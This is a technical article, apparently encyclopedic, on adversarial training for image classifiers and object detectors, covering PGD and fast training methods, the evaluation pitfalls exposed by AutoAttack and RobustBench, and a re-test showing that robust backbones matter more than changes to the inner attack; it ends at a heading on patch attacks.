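# Adversarial training for object detection, segmentation, LiDAR, speech and malware detection

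## Adversarial training in image classification and what other tasks change

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters the inputs, within a stated limit, so that the model does badly on them, and the model then learns from the altered inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers have since carried the method over to systems that find objects in street scenes, transcribe speech or flag malicious software. (Generative adversarial networks and domain-adversarial training share the word "adversarial" but are different techniques.)

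Adversarial training addresses the vulnerability of nearly all neural networks to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the model get them wrong. For pictures, the change can be too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary classifier labelled 95.01% of test pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attack that changed each colour value by at most 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, reduced accuracy to 0.00%.

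Figures like these depend on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The largest change allowed is the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), here 8/255 of the colour range for every value in the picture. A white-box attack assumes the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to a small change in each input value. In a transfer attack, an attacker without that access builds the altered picture on a different model and hopes it works on the target too. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered pictures, and robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked ones.

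### The objective and the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, the loss L being a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

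Here x is an image, y its correct label, 𝒟 the data distribution, and 𝒮 the set of changes δ that the threat model allows. The inner maximization searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization searches for weights that keep the loss low under that change. If the loss were small for every image under its worst allowed change, no attack within the threat model could succeed.

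Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the loss. The attack moves every value by the step size α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings the result back within the budget if it falls outside. When the budget limits each value separately, the projection clips each value to its allowed range. The method is called projected gradient descent because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

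On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. With these settings, an attack on three colour values of 100, 150 and 252 starts from a random point within the budget, such as 107, 147 and 254. If the gradient there is (0.03, −0.40, 0.001), the attack uses only the signs and moves each value by 2, giving 109, 145 and 256. The budget allows at most 108 for the first value, so projection pulls 109 back to 108. The 145 is within the budget and stays. The 256 is also within the budget, but it becomes 255, the maximum colour value. Training used seven such steps, which can move a value 14 levels, almost the full width of the 16-level window around the original.

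The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε from the original image. It needs much less computation, but it relies on one gradient holding across the whole range of allowed changes.

Adversarial training runs one of these attacks inside every training step. It attacks the current batch of pictures using the current weights, computes the loss on the altered pictures, and updates the weights to reduce that loss. The loss can have many local maxima around a picture, so PGD might stop at one well below the highest. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The runs ended in many different places but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They justified the weight update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient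 at the worst-case input can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Real networks break the theorem's assumptions because they are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the better evidence is that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step white-box PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Under seven-step transfer attacks, its accuracy was 64.2% when the attack came from a separately trained copy of the same defended network and 86.0% when it came from a copy without the defence. Testing only with that last attack would have overstated its robustness by a factor of nearly two. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against PGD learned nothing and gave every image the same label.

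Later work on image classifiers supports five general claims about adversarial training, all of which can be tested on other kinds of models.

### Training against k attack steps costs about k + 1 times as much

Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more, so training against seven PGD steps should take about eight times as long as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues measured 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for the seven-step version, which is 6.9 times as long.

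They also found a way to avoid most of this. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the image with almost no extra computation. "Free" adversarial training uses both gradients to update the weights and the perturbation together. It repeats this m times on each batch but makes m times fewer passes through the data, so the total work stays about the same as in ordinary training.

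Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to the single FGSM step, which most researchers had abandoned, but started it from a random point within the perturbation budget instead of from the original image. One pass through the data then takes as much computation as two ordinary passes. They also added general speed-ups, such as lower-precision arithmetic, to both their method and the others.

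| Training on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Measured by | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Shafahi and colleagues | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| PGD, 7 steps | Shafahi and colleagues | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 |
| Free, m = 8 | Shafahi and colleagues | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps, with speed-ups | Wong and colleagues | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| Free, m = 8, with speed-ups | Wong and colleagues | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
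| One step, random start, step size 10/255 | Wong and colleagues | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step, no random start | Wong and colleagues | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |

The two groups used different networks and attacks of different strength (20 PGD steps versus 50, each with ten restarts), so rows can be compared fairly only within a group. Wong and colleagues present one-step training as equal to PGD training. It does match the older published figure of 45.8%, but it is more than four points behind PGD training with the same speed-ups.

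The last row shows the danger of one-step training, which Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to withstand the one-step attack but has no resistance to PGD, while its clean accuracy looks normal. Doubling the step size to 16/255 had the same result even with a random start. Larger perturbation budgets make the problem worse. At a budget of 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 22.24% accuracy under PGD for one-step training with a random start, against 30.65% for training with ten PGD steps. The problem persists, and *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging how well newer fast methods avoid it.

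### Clean accuracy falls

In the table, seven-step PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 7.8 points. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the same loss for all 186 defended models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, by comparing each with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.47 on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of picture in a hundred classes) and 8.52 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at 4/255. About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss barely changes on CIFAR-10 (7.92) but falls to 13.96 on CIFAR-100.

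These averages probably understate the loss of clean accuracy in one respect, because many of the defended models had extra training data and most of the undefended ones did not. But the best defended models now come close to undefended models. The leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy, compared with 94.78% for the undefended model at the bottom of the same list. The leading entry is a far larger network and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

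### Many defences fail under stronger or adaptive attacks

A defence can defeat an attack without making the model more robust. This happens in gradient masking, where the gradients vanish or point the wrong way and PGD fails to find damaging inputs that still exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, roughly 8/255.

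They also list warning signs: a one-step attack does more damage than a many-step one, a transfer attack does more than a white-box attack, or random guessing finds damaging inputs that PGD missed. A larger budget should make the attack more successful, and with no limit on the change the attack should always succeed.

Masking can arise by accident. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, has almost no gradient when a classifier is nearly certain of its answer, so a model that merely gives more extreme scores can look robust to PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

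$$\text{loss} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator of the new loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by a thousand leaves this ratio unchanged, so it doesn't affect the attack. Croce and Hein's test suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks: a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically, using cross-entropy; the same version using a form of the new loss that targets particular wrong classes; FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage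 points lower for 13 models.

Researchers disagree about how far a fixed suite of attacks can be trusted. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that such attacks cannot be automated. RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, runs AutoAttack on every entry and also records any lower figure that an adaptive attack achieves. This can change the ranking. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a method called MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but an adaptive attack cuts it to 73.10%. The model it builds on therefore ranks first, with 73.71%. Four published defences further down the list score below 2%.

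That leader dates from 2024, as do the newest models on the leaderboard, Bunzel noted in July 2026. On CIFAR-100 at the same budget, the RobustBench leader has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, Bunzel gives 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy for the top entry. That entry is also a MeanSparse model, and its robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack alone, so the robust figure may be somewhat high.

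### Protection is weak outside the budget and type of change used in training

Mądry and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded 0.3. The kind of limit matters too. The budgets so far cap the change to each colour value. Others cap the overall size of the change, or cap how many values may change, which lets a few pixels change a great deal. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model robust to small changes everywhere may be much weaker against large changes in a few places, which existing leaderboards do not test. The choice of budget also affects which defence looks best, even under the same kind of limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the cap on overall size for CIFAR-10 models, 17 defences moved at least five places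 in the ranking.

The most pessimistic result comes from Dai and colleagues, who tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that worst-case robustness across those attacks was below random guessing. This measure is harsh because it counts only a model's worst result.

This can be fixed with little extra training, though, if the defender knows what to train for. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes taking models trained for one kind of limit and briefly training them on another. After three more passes through the data on CIFAR-10, or one on ImageNet, they performed almost as well as models of the same design trained for the new limit from the start.

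### More data and better pre-training help

The clearest comparison on RobustBench of training with and without extra data is between two entries from the same 2020 paper that use the same network design. The extra data raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 57.14% to 65.87%. It also raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%, recovering part of what was lost to adversarial training. The extra images can be synthetic, and the leading entries used tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

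The leaderboard evidence for pre-training, which means training on another dataset first, is less clear. A 2019 entry that used it reaches 54.92%, against 44.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues, but the two models also differ in other ways. The effect of pre-training matters for other vision tasks because object detectors usually start from a backbone, a feature-extracting network already trained to classify images, and that backbone can itself be adversarially trained.

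### What other tasks change

A classifier gives one answer per picture, and an attack either changes it or does not. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, or about two million answers for a street photograph of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. Attacks on these systems can partly succeed, and the attacker has to choose a goal, such as hiding one pedestrian, filling the road with phantom cars or spoiling as many pixels as possible. Each goal needs a different inner attack during training, and training against one may do little to protect against the others.

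Detectors also train on several losses, typically one for the class of a box and one for its position, and the gradients of these losses can have opposite signs. If raising a certain colour value increases the class loss at a rate of 0.3 and reduces the position loss at a rate of 0.5, the gradient of the sum is −0.2. A PGD step on the sum therefore lowers the value, which makes the object easier to classify correctly. Depending on the attacker's goal, an attack on the total loss can thus be weaker than an attack on one part of it.

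Accuracy is an average over pictures, but the standard measures for detection and segmentation pool the whole test set. AP50 is a detector's average precision when a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least one half. Average precision summarises what share of the reported boxes are correct as the detector reports more of them, starting with the most confident. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) takes, for each class, the number of pixels that both the prediction and the truth assign to it, divides by the number that either assigns to it, and averages the results over classes. A confident false box in one photograph can therefore lower the credit for correct boxes in another, and a rare class counts for as much in mIoU as a common one. AutoAttack combines four attacks and passes a picture only if it survives all of them, which has no direct equivalent here because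 these measures don't pass or fail single pictures. A ten-point fall in AP50 also doesn't mean the same as a ten-point fall in accuracy.

Speech recognisers produce sequences of words, usually scored by word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a recogniser transcribes "turn on the light" as "turn off light", it makes one substitution and one deletion in four words, so the WER is 50%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts enough extra words. Many recognisers also choose each word partly from the words before it, so altering one moment of audio can cause errors in later words whose audio the attacker didn't change.

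Systems that verify a speaker's identity or detect synthetic speech reduce a recording to one score and compare it with a threshold. Evaluators measure their performance with the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. The EER needs some care under attack, because recalculating it on attacked recordings in effect moves the threshold to suit the attack, which a system already in use could not do.

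The clipping step in PGD assumes that an attacker can change every input value independently, which is often false outside digital images. Someone who sticks a printed patch on a road sign can change a small area by any amount but can't change the rest. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and produces a list of points in space. An attacker may add, remove or move these points, so the length of the input can change too. Sound played through a loudspeaker picks up the echo of the room before it reaches the microphone. Programs are the most awkward case because altering a single byte can stop one from running. Many malware detectors also work on numbers computed from the file, and a gradient step can easily produce a combination of numbers that no working program has.

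## Object detectors: a re-test of earlier defences and training from a robust backbone

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups adapted adversarial training to object detectors, most of them by changing the inner attack that runs during training. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, re-tested three of these methods with a slightly different attack. One gave no protection, and the other two did no better than the simplest version of adversarial training. Li and colleagues then got much larger gains by starting training from a robust backbone, a choice the earlier work had neglected.

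### The parts of a detector and its loss

*Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector as a backbone, a neck and two heads. The backbone turns the picture into grids of features. The neck combines grids of different resolutions, which helps with objects of different sizes. The classification head scores candidate boxes for each class, and the regression head corrects their position and size. Several candidates usually cover the same object, so a final step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily.

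One-stage detectors, such as SSD and YOLO, make their predictions in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify and refine them. In either case the training loss for a picture with K objects is, in its basic form, a sum of two terms per object:

$$L_{\text{det}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,l_{\text{cls}}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + l_{\text{reg}}(\hat{b}_i, b_i)\,\big]$$

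The first term grows as the predicted class ŷ gets further from the true class y, and the second as the predicted box gets further from the true box b. The simplest form of adversarial training for detectors replaces the classifier's loss with this sum and changes nothing else. The early papers all argued that this method was not good enough.

### Three changes to the inner attack

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, computed the gradients of the class loss and the box loss for the same picture and found that they differed in size and often in direction. The class and box heads share a backbone but use different information from it. A change that makes a dog's fur look more like a cat's raises the class loss, but it might also sharpen the dog's outline and so lower the box loss. An attack on the sum of the losses therefore has to trade one off against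 the other. The conflict is only partial, since attacks on the class loss alone also made the boxes worse and attacks on the box loss also caused wrong classes, which Zhang and Wang attributed to the shared backbone.

Their method, MTD (for "multi-task domain"), attacks the class loss and the box loss separately instead of attacking their sum. It makes two altered copies of each training picture, one with an FGSM step that raises the class loss and one with a step that raises the box loss, and trains on the copy with the higher total loss. Suppose the class attack produces a class loss of 4 and a box loss of 1, while the box attack produces 2.5 and 2. The totals are 5 and 4.5, so MTD trains on the first copy.

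Zhang and Wang tested this on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs of objects from 20 classes. With a budget of 8/255, an SSD detector trained with MTD had an AP50 of 48.0 on clean pictures and 29.1 under an attack on the class loss. Training against the plain sum gave 38.7 and 18.3, and an ordinary SSD had 72.1 and 1.5.

Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, saw a different problem. An attack can raise the total loss a great deal by ruining the prediction for one object and leaving the rest alone, and a class with many boxes in the picture counts for more than a class with one. Their method, CWAT (class-wise adversarial training), attacks this loss instead:

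$$L_{\text{cw}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\big[\min(l_{\text{cls},j},\,6) + \min(l_{\text{reg},j},\,6)\big]$$

Here C is the number of classes in the picture and n_c is the number of boxes of class c. Once a box's class loss reaches 6, raising it further doesn't increase the attack's objective, so the gradient comes from the other boxes. Averaging within each class before averaging across classes gives each class equal weight. In a picture with nine boxes on people and one on a dog, this raises the dog's weight from a tenth to a half.

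The benefit of balancing the classes depended on how crowded the pictures were. Under a ten-step PGD attack on the class loss, CWAT scored 22.4 on PASCAL VOC, slightly below the 22.9 of a version that capped the losses but did not balance the classes. On COCO, a larger dataset with 80 classes and more objects per picture, CWAT scored 14.2 and the version without balancing scored 10.0.

YOLO detectors have a third loss, besides the class and box losses, for the objectness score, which is the predicted probability that a box contains any object. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, found that this score was by far the weakest point of YOLOv4. The detector had a clean AP50 of 80.1 on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. A ten-step PGD attack at 8/255 lowered AP50 by 9.6 points when aimed at the class loss, by 10.7 when aimed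 at the box loss and by 55.8 when aimed at the objectness loss. The objectness attack filled the images with false detections.

Choi and Tian extended MTD's selection rule to three altered copies, one per loss. Under a 4/255 objectness attack on KITTI, the resulting detector scored 42.3, compared with 36.1 for MTD and 28.4 for ordinary training. Training against the objectness attack alone scored higher, at 49.4. On traffic pictures from COCO, however, the choice of loss for the inner attack made little difference, and all the adversarially trained versions scored between 31.7 and 34.8.

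Their figures also cast doubt on the idea that conflicting gradients severely weaken an attack on the summed loss. On KITTI, attacking all three losses together lowered AP50 by 55.5 points, almost exactly as much as attacking the objectness loss alone.

### The re-test

The third defence that Li and colleagues examined changes the detector itself. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (AARD), Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) started from the large drop in performance on clean pictures in earlier work, which they measured at nearly 30 points for MTD. When they trained an adversarially trained detector a little further on attacked pictures, its loss on most clean pictures went up. Training it further on clean pictures raised its loss on most attacked ones.

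To fix this, Dong and colleagues processed clean and attacked images with different weights. A small extra network, the discriminator, checks each image for signs of an attack, and its output sets the proportions in which the detector mixes several sets of convolution filters. Another component trains the features to retain enough information to reconstruct the clean image. They reported about the same clean performance as an ordinary SSD and an AP50 of 41.5 under an attack on the class loss. If both figures had held up, the detector would have gained robustness with almost no loss of clean performance.

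The weak point of such a design is the discriminator. An attack that gets past it meets filters meant for clean pictures.

According to Li and colleagues, earlier papers had tested with FGSM or with PGD steps as large as the whole budget, which makes the search coarse. If the attack starts from the original picture with a budget of 8 and a step size of 8, each colour value can only end up 8 lower, unchanged or 8 higher (leaving aside values close to black or white). With steps of 2, there are nine possible positions, and the attack can correct itself gradually. Li and colleagues tried step sizes of a tenth, a quarter, a half and the whole of the budget, and a quarter did the most damage. They then ran 20 steps of that size against AARD, using its inventors' code and weights and the same budget of 8/255. The discriminator, which recognised large changes, missed a series of small ones, and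 AP50 fell to 0.7, lower than for an ordinary SSD.

The table gives their AP50 on PASCAL VOC. "Attacked" means attacked with PGD on the class loss. The last three rows use the new training recipe explained below.

| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, attacked | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | – | – |
| Plain sum of losses | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
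| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Plain sum, new recipe | 58.2 | 25.2 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| MTD, new recipe | 58.3 | 25.1 | 70.0 | 30.8 |
| CWAT, new recipe | 57.4 | 27.7 | 69.0 | 32.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the earlier papers gave "a false sense of security". That is fair for AARD but too harsh for CWAT. The CWAT paper reported scores of 51.3 on clean images and 22.4 under attack, close to the 54.2 and 21.0 in the re-test. MTD's score under attack is well below the original 29.1, but the stronger attack may not explain the whole drop, because Li and colleagues trained their own copy, which has a much higher clean score than the original.

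The supposed advantage of MTD and CWAT over the plain sum of the two losses has almost disappeared. Choi and Tian's results on YOLOv4 are consistent with this, since MTD scored below the plain sum on both of their datasets. The gradients of the two losses do conflict, but avoiding the conflict seems to help little.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (August 2026) still cites the original AARD result, describing AARD as better than MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images.

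### Training from a robust backbone

Developers usually pre-train a backbone on ImageNet, then attach a neck and heads and train the whole detector on a smaller set of pictures with labelled boxes. None of the three earlier methods started from an adversarially trained backbone. The original MTD detectors were trained from scratch, and CWAT started from a detector already trained on clean pictures, so the backbones were trained on attacked pictures only during detection training. Li and colleagues suspected that this was not enough, because adversarial training needs a lot of data and detection datasets are small. PASCAL VOC has 16,551 training pictures, compared with over a million in ImageNet.

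Their recipe has three parts:

- The backbone comes from a classifier that other researchers had already adversarially trained on ImageNet.
- The whole detector then goes through free adversarial training with four repeats per batch (m = 4).
- The backbone's learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is a tenth of the rate for the rest of the detector. The optimizer is AdamW, a common choice for newer detectors.

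For Faster R-CNN trained on the plain sum, this raised AP50 from 58.5 to 69.7 on clean pictures and from 19.0 to 32.2 under attack. The ordinary detector scores 80.4 on clean pictures, so the gap fell from 21.9 points to 10.7. SSD improved less, which Li and colleagues attribute to its smaller input pictures.

They also changed the backbone, its learning rate and the optimizer one at a time on Faster R-CNN. With an older optimizer (SGD) and the full learning rate throughout, replacing an ordinary ImageNet backbone with a robust one raised the clean score from 44.6 to 64.7 and the attacked score from 15.7 to 29.0. Cutting the backbone's learning rate to a tenth raised the scores to 67.9 and 31.1, and switching to AdamW raised them to 69.7 and 32.2. The backbone therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

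However, detection training can easily destroy this robustness. With AdamW and the full learning rate, the detector scored only 54.2 and 21.2, little better under attack than one that had started from an ordinary backbone. Freezing the backbone during detection training, so that all of its robustness came from ImageNet classification, gave 64.5 and 30.0.

Li and colleagues trained detectors with ordinary backbones for up to ten times as long, but the detectors' robustness levelled off far below that of the new recipe. Doubling the new recipe's training time raised the clean score by 0.4 and lowered the attacked score by 1.0, though they describe the result as modest gains.

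Ten-step PGD training with the same backbone scored 68.9 on clean pictures and 32.4 under attack, practically the same as free training, but took about ten times as long. The number of repeats in free training, m, adjusts the balance between clean and robust performance. With m = 2, the detector scored 75.7 on clean pictures, less than five points below the ordinary detector, and 25.7 under attack.

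Adversarially training a backbone on ImageNet typically takes three or four times as long as ordinary training. But many detectors can use the same backbone, and several robust backbones are free to download.

### The backbone matters more than the head

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on COCO, which has 118,287 training pictures, with a budget of 4/255. They tested three detectors with very different heads: the two-stage Faster R-CNN; FCOS, which predicts boxes in one stage, directly from points in the picture; and DN-DETR, which uses a transformer to predict all objects at once. They also tried two robust backbones, the widely used ResNet-50 and the more modern ConvNeXt-T, which has a similar number of parameters. Each cell gives the clean AP50 followed by the AP50 under an attack on the class loss.

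| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarial training, robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial training, robust ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

With the same robust backbone, the three detectors score within 2.5 points of each other under attack. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T raises each detector's score under attack by 4 to 7 points. Part of this gain comes from ConvNeXt-T being a better network, since the clean scores rise too. But the detectors also keep a larger share of their clean performance under attack, 58% to 62% with ConvNeXt-T compared with 52% to 56% with ResNet-50.

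The quality of the pre-training also matters. Two groups had adversarially trained the same ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet with different methods, reaching 44.4% and 48.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Detectors built on the more robust version scored two to three points higher under attack.

Attacks also transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone and different heads than between detectors with different backbones, although the difference could be small. For example, DN-DETR with ResNet-50 scored about 34 on images altered to fool the other two ResNet-50 detectors, and between 35 and 36 on images altered to fool the ConvNeXt-T detectors.

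Li and colleagues explain this by arguing that a small disturbance in the image can grow as it passes from layer to layer, so it is best to suppress it early. To check this, they split a ResNet-50 classifier into two halves with about equal numbers of parameters and adversarially trained one half while freezing the other. Training the early half gave 38.6% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, while training the late half gave 9.9%. Training the early half also gave higher accuracy on clean images, at 80.6% against 76.2%. The experiment used a classifier on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rather than a detector, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

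They used the finding to redesign the three detectors, enlarging the backbone and shrinking the heads to keep the speed about the same. All three improved, but only by 0.8 to 1.6 points under attack.

Small objects remain a serious weakness. On COCO's stricter score, which averages precision over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the detectors with a robust ResNet-50 scored between 5 and 7 on small objects under attack, compared with 22 to 27 on large ones. Clean performance explains only part of this gap. Li and colleagues point out that small objects are harder to detect in clean pictures too, and conclude that robustness at each size follows clean performance. But Faster R-CNN kept 55% of its clean score on large objects under attack and only 37% on small ones (5.6 out of 15.0), and the other two detectors show a similar difference. Most of the errors caused by the attacks were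 missed objects and patches of background reported as objects.

The recipe also worked on panoptic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel and separates individual objects of the same class. The standard score, panoptic quality, combines how many objects the network finds with how well it outlines them. A 2022 benchmark by Daza and colleagues reported a panoptic quality of 15.9 under attack for an adversarially trained network. That network's weights were not public, so Li and colleagues compared the benchmark's attack with their own on ordinary networks of the same design. Panoptic quality was 12.3 under the benchmark's attack and 1.5 under theirs. Their own robust network scored 20.6 under the stronger attack, again at 4/255. PIR-AT, a method for semantic segmentation, also starts from a robust backbone.

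### Using attacked pictures to raise clean performance

Adversarial training normally lowers clean performance, but training on very small attacks can raise it. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, developed Det-AdvProp, which typically uses a budget of only 1/255. It makes one altered copy of the picture from the class loss and one from the box loss, keeps the more damaging copy, as MTD does, and trains on it alongside the clean picture.

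The crucial difference is that Det-AdvProp keeps separate batch normalization statistics for clean and attacked pictures, because their features have different averages. Batch normalization is a layer that rescales features using their average and spread. After training, developers discard the statistics for attacked pictures and use the detector like any other.

On COCO, Det-AdvProp raised the stricter average precision of the EfficientDet-D3 detector from 46.8 to 47.6, while MTD-style training at the same budget lowered it to 45.3. Det-AdvProp takes about three times as long as ordinary training, but ordinary training for three times as long reached only 47.0, so the extra time doesn't fully explain the gain. The gain was larger on images with noise, blur, snow and similar damage, where the score rose from 28.8 to 30.8.

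These tests measure robustness to accidental damage and provide little evidence about deliberate attacks. There is no obvious reason why a detector that uses only its clean statistics, and was trained at an eighth of the budget used in the PASCAL VOC tests, would withstand PGD at 8/255.

The same paper's finding on pre-training is compatible with that of Li and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Some of its detectors started from backbones trained on attacked ImageNet pictures, and the advantage largely vanished after ordinary training on COCO, which did nothing to preserve it. Li and colleagues found that robustness survives when the detector continues to see attacked pictures and the backbone changes slowly, and that a full learning rate can wipe out most of it. The caveat is that one finding concerns damaged pictures and the other deliberate attacks.

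### How strong was the attack?

For their own results, Li and colleagues used 20 steps of PGD with three losses: the class loss, the box loss and CWAT's class-balanced combination. They decided against AutoAttack because it is slow on detectors and partly specific to classification. All three attacks therefore follow gradients with a fixed step size, and none would expose a detector whose gradients are misleading. However, attacks transferred from other detectors did less damage than white-box attacks, so one warning sign of such masking is absent.

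Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, retrained SSD with MTD and tested it on PASCAL VOC with six attacks of 40 to 100 steps each, which gives some idea of how the class-loss attack compares with others. Their budget caps the overall size of the change at 5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 300 by 300 pixel image, a change of that size shifts each colour value by about 2.5 levels out of 255.

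The detector had a clean AP50 of 64.1. PGD on the class loss reduced it to 16.8, and DAG, an attack that pushes boxes towards chosen wrong classes, reduced it to 15.1. The other four attacks, which included ones designed to make objects vanish, invent objects and swap labels, left AP50 between 32 and 39. On two other MTD-trained detectors in the same study, the class-loss attack was the strongest. The class-loss attack is therefore a reasonable test of robustness, but a detector's true worst-case AP50 may be a few points lower. Lébé and colleagues did not test the robust-backbone detectors, so the evidence for those is indirect.

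Their study also shows that training against two losses protects less well against attacks built differently. They combined MTD with a network designed to limit how much its output changes when the input does. The combination did slightly worse than the MTD-trained SSD on the two attacks used in training (13.2 versus 16.8 on the class loss) but better on the other four, including DAG (20.3 versus 15.1) and label swapping (53.7 versus 38.4).

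The larger gap in the three-loss test is objectness, the score for whether a box contains anything. SSD treats "background" as one more class, so an attack on its class loss also covers objectness. YOLOv4 scores objectness separately, and testing it with only the class and box losses would have missed an attack more than five times as damaging. Faster R-CNN's first stage also scores regions for objectness, and none of the three attacks targets that score alone. Applying the test to another detector therefore requires checking which losses that detector has.

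All these attacks spread small changes over the whole image. *PBCAT* (2025) adapts adversarial training to attackers who can instead put a printed patch in the scene.

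## Object detectors against adversarial patches: repeated rounds of attack and retraining

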